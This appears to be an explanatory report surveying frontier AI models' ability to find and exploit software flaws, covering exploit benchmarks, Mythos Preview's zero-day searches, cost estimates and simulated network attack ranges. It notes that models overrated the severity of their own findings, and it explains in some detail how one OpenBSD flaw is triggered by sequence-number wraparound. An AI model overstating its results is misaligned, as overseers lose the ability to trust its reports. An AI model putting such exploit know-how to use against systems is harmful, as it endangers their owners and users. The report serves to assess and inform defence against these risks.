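| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. Only three of GPT-5.4's 54 exploits still worked, and none of the weaker models' did. Decades of work on defences still provide substantial protection, but these defences were supposed to make exploitation impractical for nearly everyone, and a model with two hours and no human help got past them 45 times.

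*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8 and kept V8's protections on, including ASLR, stack canaries and the heap sandbox. Each model received the patch for each flaw, which real attackers can also study once a fix is out. Models had three attempts per flaw and 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley recorded which of 16 capabilities each model achieved, from running the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, and grouped these into five tiers. The table below gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier in at least one attempt, with the top tier split across the last two rows.

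| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the patched part of the code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Has a primitive inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Has a primitive outside the heap sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Hijacks control flow | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Executes arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row means little, because a model with the patch can see where the flaw is. Most of the eight publicly available models in the study could trigger many of the flaws, and several could build primitives inside the heap sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws with a plain scaffold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 21 because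 it includes a second set of runs in which the scaffold urged the model to continue or to wrap up.

ExploitBench scores exploits with a program, not an AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read any location in memory, for example, the program puts a random number somewhere and compares it with the exploit's answer. The exploit must pass each check three times, with a different memory layout each time. These repeated checks caught 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address, which works only until the layout changes.

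On V8 with the protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym. The two results are compatible because experts knew or strongly suspected that the ExploitBench flaws would allow code execution, whereas many of those in ExploitGym probably don't. ExploitBench also provides the patch and counts the best of three attempts, while ExploitGym normally withholds the patch and allows one attempt. The lower figure is a better guide to the danger from a typical V8 bug report, and the higher one to the danger from a flaw already known to be serious.

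Attempts by Mythos Preview cost $204 each on average, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. Attacks on browsers have been rare partly because few people can write the exploits. An AI that can write them for roughly $1,400 each is therefore better evidence of a new stage in cyber risk than any puzzle score.

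These results cover only one step of an attack. Lee and Brumley tested V8 outside the browser, and Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in V8 to taking over a single tab. Reaching the rest of the computer takes another exploit to escape the process sandbox. Lee and Brumley also didn't test whether the exploits would work when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact software version, though one result suggests that reliability isn't a general weakness. The public exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost always. Lee had discussed the approach it used with the original exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

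### A perfect score, and flaws too new to remember

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Less than four months earlier, OpenAI's best publicly available model had achieved code execution on at most one of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

Models could have produced some of these results from memory, because the flaws and explanations of how to exploit them are public, and Lee and Brumley put their test environments online. Their randomised checks stop a model from reusing a remembered address, but it could still reuse a remembered method, and they don't claim to have ruled that out. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs in a few of their own tests on Linux kernel flaws.

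OpenAI had the same concern and built a second test from 20 more recent high-severity V8 flaws, dated June to August 2026. Astra again achieved code execution far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit chain. These results are for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not with its default settings.

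Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Astra's lead. They also matter less here than in puzzle tests, because someone attacking with an n-day can look up the same published explanations, and a model that has memorised them is just as useful to that person. The 100% is misleading only as a forecast of how Astra would do with a flaw that nobody has written about. The newer test is better for that forecast, but 20 flaws are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For example, if a model hypothetically exploited 15 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

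Anthropic's newer models differ more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model had improved at finding flaws but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Claude Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and Anthropic reports that it scored well above Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test.

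### Fifteen benchmarks in one index

With so many tests, it is hard to tell how unusual any one model is. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which involve building exploits, into a single index. Indexes of this kind usually assume that each model has one level of ability, C, that each test has one level of difficulty, D, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

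score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer fits the values to all the known scores. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The formula also shows why nearly saturated tests barely separate strong models. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model two points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one four points above it scores 98%, so doubling the lead adds only ten percentage points. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked so similar at first. Another is that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym separated GPT-5.5 from the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026.

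That version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have appeared around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI had to choose the highest achievable score for some tests, and set it at 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. The exact ExploitGym figure makes little difference as long as it is at least 50%.

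The seven-month figure measures timing and can't be converted into an amount of extra danger. It also rests on fewer tests than it seems to, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and a test of stealing cryptocurrency by exploiting the programs that hold it. Other tests in the index measure quite different skills, such as turning plain English into computer commands or writing rules that detect attacks. Test conditions also vary. The protections are off for the ExploitGym scores and on for the ExploitBench ones, and some tests count a single attempt while others give credit if any of eight or twelve attempts succeeds.

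A single score for each model also doesn't show which kinds of targets the model is good at exploiting. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the index, but in ExploitGym GPT-5.5 exploited 22 Linux kernel flaws and Mythos Preview only 12. Someone who runs Linux servers might reasonably worry more about GPT-5.5.

Partial credit causes a similar problem. Epoch AI scores ExploitBench by the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model achieves across the flaws. A model that achieves eight of the 16 on every flaw would score 50%, as would one that achieves all 16 on half of the flaws and none on the rest. The first never produces a working exploit, so it is useful only to an attacker with the skill to finish the exploit, while the second gives anyone who can run it code execution on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

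## Unknown flaws that AI has found in real software

When a model is tested on old flaws, there is always some doubt about whether it found them or remembered them from its training data. A zero-day removes most of that doubt, because if nobody had published the flaw when the model found it, the answer can't have been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues turned from benchmarks to real software partly for this reason. A model may still draw on similar flaws it has read about, but human researchers do that too.

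A zero-day found by a model proves only that the model found a flaw once. Its significance for cyber risk depends on how many attempts failed, how much of the work an expert did, and whether the flaw was worth finding.

### The first finds

In November 2024, Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the day Google reported it, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such an error in widely used software.

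In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a flaw in the Linux kernel without a scaffold. He had first tried the model on a flaw he already knew about. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found that flaw in 8 of 100 attempts and raised 28 false alarms. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw only once in 100 attempts, but another of its reports described a flaw that was new to him. Heelan had chosen the code, and he had to read the reports to notice the new flaw.

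That August, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that DARPA had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

In early 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for flaws on a much larger scale. Carlini and colleagues write that the model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords would get a 5.

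Anthropic then started many agents, each in an isolated container that held the program and its source code but had no internet connection. It had each agent focus on a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw, starting with the highest-rated files. It essentially prompted each agent to find a security vulnerability in the program. The agent would read the code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to test the guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the flaw.

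A sanitizer like those in CyberGym detected crashes caused by memory errors. Anthropic had earlier used the same kind of check on Firefox reports from Opus 4.6, and all 112 it sent to Mozilla described real bugs. Another Mythos Preview agent then read each of the new reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial. Human contractors checked the most serious remaining flaws before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

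The crash detector doesn't help with logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because nothing crashes. The model's judgement and the human check matter much more for these flaws.

In almost all cases, nobody guided the agents between the prompt and the report. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The flaw let anyone on the internet gain root access to a machine running the file-sharing service NFS, because the code could copy 400 bytes into a space with room for 96. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model in the evening to find a remotely exploitable flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Such results would mark a new stage, because two of the hardest steps would no longer require an expert. The evidence would be stronger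 if they had also counted the overnight attempts that failed. Over several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a remote exploit.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that years of human review had missed. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and firewalls often run it.

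Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let a receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender needs to resend only the missing bytes. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. For example, if it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one gap, which starts at byte 11.

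OpenBSD checks that the end of the range in a new acknowledgement is plausible, but doesn't check the start. This is usually harmless. To do damage, an attacker needs a single range that both deletes the only gap and makes OpenBSD add a new one after it. The start of that range would have to be both no higher than 11 and higher than 20, which looks impossible.

A start can count as both below 11 and above 20 because the numbers wrap around at 2^32, as hours do on a clock. OpenBSD compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, treating any result of 2^31 or more as negative. If the attacker sends a start of 2^31 + 15, subtracting 11 gives 2^31 + 4, which counts as negative, so OpenBSD treats the start as below 11. Subtracting 20 gives 2^31 − 5, which is positive, so OpenBSD also treats the start as above 20. It then deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new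 gap to the deleted one, and crashes.

An attacker could use this flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers such connections, but not to take control of it.

### What a find costs

Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000. They uncovered this flaw, which was the most serious, and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding a flaw like this was therefore closer to $20,000 than to $50, though that sum also paid for the lesser findings.

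This estimate is rough because it rests on one success. Suppose every run costs $20 and has the same small, independent chance of finding a flaw this serious. One success in 1,000 runs gives a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the expected cost of finding one such flaw could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000. If the chance really is 1 in 1,000, a searcher who spends $20,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and would have to spend about $60,000 to raise that to 95%. Real runs aren't independent, because each agent takes a different file and a second thousand runs would search the same code again.

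The figures also leave out the labor of building the scaffold and checking the reports. Still, an attacker without an expert can now spend $20,000 on rented computers and have a reasonable chance of a result. A search of the video software FFmpeg cost about half as much and found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that years of automated testing had missed.

### How serious the flaws were

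Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They chose the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that, if this held for the remaining reports, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from late May, covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 90.6% of them were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. Agreement was lower than in the first sample, and the difference is too large to be chance. The early reports were probably clearer cases, or the reviewers judged them by a different standard.

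In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers know best how people use their software, although they may be inclined to play down its flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

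By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by all its Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. This rate includes bugs that others had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. It also can't be applied to the whole list, because the firms reviewed the most serious candidates first. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws. That count is a more demanding measure, but it depends on how fast maintainers work as well as on how good the reports are.

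The model overrates the severity of the flaws it finds, and the headline totals are too high. Even if they were cut sharply, they would still include thousands of real, previously unreported flaws in software that people had been checking for years.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The exploit benchmarks support the claim about exploitation, but it is harder to test whether the model is also a leap in finding flaws.

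Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations. The total was 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May.

Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. The number of flaws found is roughly the money spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar, and Epoch AI could measure only the number of flaws. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as before, an older model no better than its predecessors could have produced the same rise.

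Firefox gives a closer comparison because both models were tested on the same software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla then fixed 271 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many, even though the easiest ones had presumably already been fixed. But the amount of effort put into the two searches may have differed greatly.

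The best-controlled comparison is Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects, where Mythos Preview found only about twice as many ordinary crashes as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also costs several times as much per token, so it may have found no more of these crashes per dollar. But the test probably understates the difference between the models, because a crash that only the stronger model can cause is likely to come from a harder bug.

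Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It sees the clearest gains in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Anthropic's record fits the point about earlier models, since its models had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software before Mythos Preview appeared.

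### Small models, pointed at the right code

The objection that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors and another worked out part of it, but most did neither, and one described the code as robust.

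Fort made the task much easier for these models by picking out the right function and sometimes adding a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve searching unaided.

A reader then found a more serious problem when he gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each. They found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but they also reported one in the corrected code in 12 of 18 runs. The models are therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it is there as when it isn't. If one function in 1,000 had such a flaw, a search at these rates would produce one real alarm and about 666 false ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because most safe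 code looks less like a known flaw than this did. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three runs on the corrected code can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 63%.

Fort replies that the surrounding system should catch these errors, and that expertise in building such systems matters more than the choice of model. AISLE's record supports this better than his tests do. Since mid-2025 it has found more than 180 publicly recorded flaws in over 30 projects, using models from several companies. In one FreeBSD release cycle, AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with finding three flaws. According to VulnCheck, AISLE also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

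In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. Anthropic partly addresses this complaint by posting a hash for each unpublished finding, a short string calculated from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, the hash proves only that Anthropic has a file of some kind.

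If Fort is right, capable teams could already find flaws before April 2026, and keeping one model from the public does little to stop them. But AISLE's system has security expertise built into it. An attacker without that expertise would need a model that can search for flaws and check them on its own, and Fort has not shown that his small models can do this.

### One flaw in curl, then many more

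curl is a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a scan that somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one of them, of low severity, and classed three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement was mostly marketing, and that this scan was no real advance on those tools.

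Later results rule out the explanation that curl had few flaws left to find. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, written a few weeks after the scan, mentions twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for the project. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the 188 it had published in its entire history up to May. Outside researchers, most of them using AI, were sending in more than one report a day. A single scan by a very strong model had missed most of the flaws that many people found using many tools. This is consistent with the OpenBSD results, where only one run in a thousand found the worst flaw.

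Only 14 of the 81 curl flaws were mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. A crash detector is therefore of little use for most of them, and reports on curl shouldn't be expected to match the near-perfect accuracy of the Firefox reports.

Anthropic's newer service for open-source projects had the same problem. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last report suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the rejections came about because curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability.

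None of the year's curl flaws appears very useful to attackers. In May, Stenberg wrote that every curl vulnerability of the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. SecurityWeek notes that there are no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a curl flaw in a real attack. For a program this well maintained, AI has so far created much more work for defenders, with little visible benefit to anyone else.

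### FrontierCyber

Counts of discovered flaws are a poor way to compare models, because the software, the budget and the people differ between counts. Epoch AI noted in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find flaws in source code. FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of off-the-shelf systems with no planted flaws, comes close to being such a benchmark.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests in which a model gets a real system, such as an up-to-date phone or a database server, and a goal, such as reading a file it has no right to read. Every model starts with the same access, tools and budget, and proves success by retrieving a flag. Irregular also sets traps to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone and gives the model access only through the browser, which can't normally see what apps are installed. If the name turns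 up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed that limit.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap too large to be chance. Some of the challenges use old software versions with known flaws, so not all 86 solutions involve zero-days, but Astra did find several zero-days that Sol had missed. One let Astra run its own code on a widely used database server, including the latest version. Another let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

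Irregular sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands before any model attempts them. It estimates difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely people have already examined the code, and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. The table shows the success rates.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
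| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy ones than on either, so the predictions did not rank the first three bands correctly. Luck may be part of the reason, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as Astra's nearly one time in three if the Medium and Hard bands had 60 challenges each. The things that make a system hard for people, such as unreadable code, may also hinder a model less.

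This makes the zeros in the Elite band harder to interpret. They are good evidence that some targets remained out of reach, and Irregular says Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But Astra did escape from a browser's sandbox in OpenAI's own tests, while the browser challenge it solved for Irregular had the sandbox switched off. Both results can be right because the two testers chose different targets, and people clearly use "hardened" to mean different things.

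### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A program that uses a weak algorithm is exposed even if its programmers made no mistakes. A program's makers can patch an ordinary flaw, but the only lasting remedy for a weak algorithm is to replace it everywhere it is used.

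In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic say their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they promptly told the US government. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

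The reaction suggests that the weaknesses are real. Both companies moved up the switch to post-quantum methods in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat". According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The NSA asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

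It is much less clear what the announcement means for AI that finds flaws on its own. The companies credit researchers who were testing models but don't explain how much of the work the models did. "Weakness" could also mean anything from a practical way to break encryption to a faster version of an attack that would still take centuries.

Anthropic had been far more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the reduced version has fewer of them. Neither attack affected any system in use.

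Outsiders could examine those results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is only a speed-up, so experts have to check the argument behind it. A computer-checked proof can help, but someone still has to check that the theorem expresses the intended claim. Outside cryptographers have no code or theorem to check for the December findings.

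## Simulated attacks on whole networks

In the haulage example, the gang still had to cross a whole network after its exploit worked. Evaluators test this part of an attack on a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where an agent can attempt a multi-step attack.

### AISI's two ranges

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but, as The Decoder notes, no passwords or other credentials.

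The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It has only seven steps, but it took longer for any model to complete. The agent has to get through ordinary computers before it reaches the industrial ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never completed the attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

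AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version and GPT-5.5 had both failed on Cooling Tower, but they got stuck on the ordinary computers, so their failures showed little about whether they could attack industrial equipment.

By the summer, several models could finish the first range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported from a joint evaluation with AISI that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and that the best completion rates were 6 and 7 out of 10. CAISI did not name these models, but they are probably GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI's chart shows Sol in first place, ahead of Mythos 5, with both close to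 finishing on average.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and planned to release it as an open-weight model by late July. One success in ten is a low rate, but an attacker could run the model again. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, while CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

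Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. With 3 successes, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 it could be from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The rise from Opus 4.6 to the best models of the summer is much harder to explain by chance, because the average number of steps also rose from 16 to 28.5.

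### Small gains over a long chain

If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is p^32. To finish 3 times in 10, an agent would need p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. To finish 6 times in 10, it would need about 98.4%.

| Success rate per step | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
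| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

A small gain in an agent's success rate per step can look like a change in kind. An agent that improved from 80% to 90% per step would still almost never complete the whole attack, but at about 96% it would succeed in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would see a long run of failures and then a sudden breakthrough, even if the agent's skill had improved steadily.

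This makes the first completed attack weaker evidence of a leap in the models' skill than it seems. A completed attack still matters to the victim, because an intruder who stalls halfway may never reach the customer records. The gain per step is also larger than it looks, because raising the success rate from 96.3% to 98.4% cuts the failure rate by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

AISI's averages don't fit this simple model very well. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, an average run would complete about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its ten runs totaled about 220 steps, including 96 from the three complete runs. The seven failed runs therefore averaged nearly 18 steps, whereas the model predicts about 12.

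The most likely explanation is that some steps are much harder than others and the failures cluster there. For example, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In the extreme case, a model would always succeed at 31 of the steps and succeed at the remaining one 30% of the time. The completion rate would again be 3 in 10, but raising it to 6 in 10 would require doubling the success rate on that one step, a substantial improvement.

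Steps can also depend on each other. An agent that overlooks a password early on may fail several later steps as a result, while one that has mapped the network well may find the rest easier. AISI can't tell from the progress charts alone whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If steps were independent, a model that finishes 60% of 32-step attacks would finish about 36% of attacks twice as long. If one hard step causes most of the failures, the model might do just as well on the longer attack, or it might never finish because the second half contains a step it can't do.

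### What more tokens buy

In the ranges, one failure doesn't have to end the attack, because the agent can try again until it runs out of tokens. Suppose each try at a step has a 70% chance of success. With one try per step, the agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 runs. The completion rate would be 5% with two tries per step, 42% with three, and 77% with four. This assumes that the tries are independent, which is generous, since an agent that misunderstands a problem may well repeat its mistake.

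A model's performance on these tests depends heavily on its token budget. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of these models could carry out the attack.

Progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. AISI shows this most clearly on its self-contained hacking tasks, where success rises steadily when plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale. If a hypothetical agent completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 steps with 100 million, going from 10 to 20 million tokens would add 1.8 steps, while going from 90 to 100 million would add less than 0.3. The agent would need a billion tokens to reach 22 steps.

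Each extra step therefore takes more tokens than the last, but AISI has not found a point where progress stops. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI's scores on this range are minimum figures, although it is uncertain whether the improvement would continue far beyond the limit. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hides more of the best models' ability. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An intruder on a network often can, for example by testing whether a stolen password opens the next machine.

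The cost would deter few attackers. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the same prices, a billion tokens of Opus 4.6 would cost about $850. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the range than Opus 4.6, so its low price doesn't yet make a complete attack cheap.

### Decoys, wrong turns and simulated staff

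The Last Ones has an intended route from start to finish. On a real network, most machines won't bring an intruder any closer to the goal, and the intruder has to work out which ones are worth attacking.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated networks with this problem in mind. Of the 156 machines in these networks, 43 are part of an attack path and 113 are decoys. An agent gets the address of an entry point and must take over as much of the network as it can within 500 actions and two hours. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on 31.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%, not counting 12 attempts that stopped because it refused on safety grounds.

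The agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no useful weakness and missed opportunities that a professional would probably have taken. In one range, the attacker was supposed to break into the company's internal wiki, find passwords in it, and use them to read the source code of another program. The agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never found the rest of the route. They failed after the technically difficult part, which suggests that an agent can be skilled at exploiting flaws without having good judgement about what to do next.

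GPT-5.5 got further in another range. It took over an exposed server, found an administrator's password in a database there, and used it to enter a second section of the network. It then took over a machine in that section, which gave it a way into a third. It missed the last password it needed and did not complete the attack. Results varied a lot between attempts. In one run, GPT-5.5 attacked a service with a standard hacking tool and failed, while in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

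When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 about specific weaknesses in the network, its score rose to 46.3%. Finding the route was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model still failed more than half of the tasks with this help. More time might also have raised the score, since two hours is short compared with the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's range.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* adds simulated employees who respond to attempts to trick them, some more careful than others. Irregular starts with a real incident and turns the attacker's decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for taking each one. It then builds a new, private network around the tree. In some scenarios, the agent has to pick out a password from a recording of a meeting.

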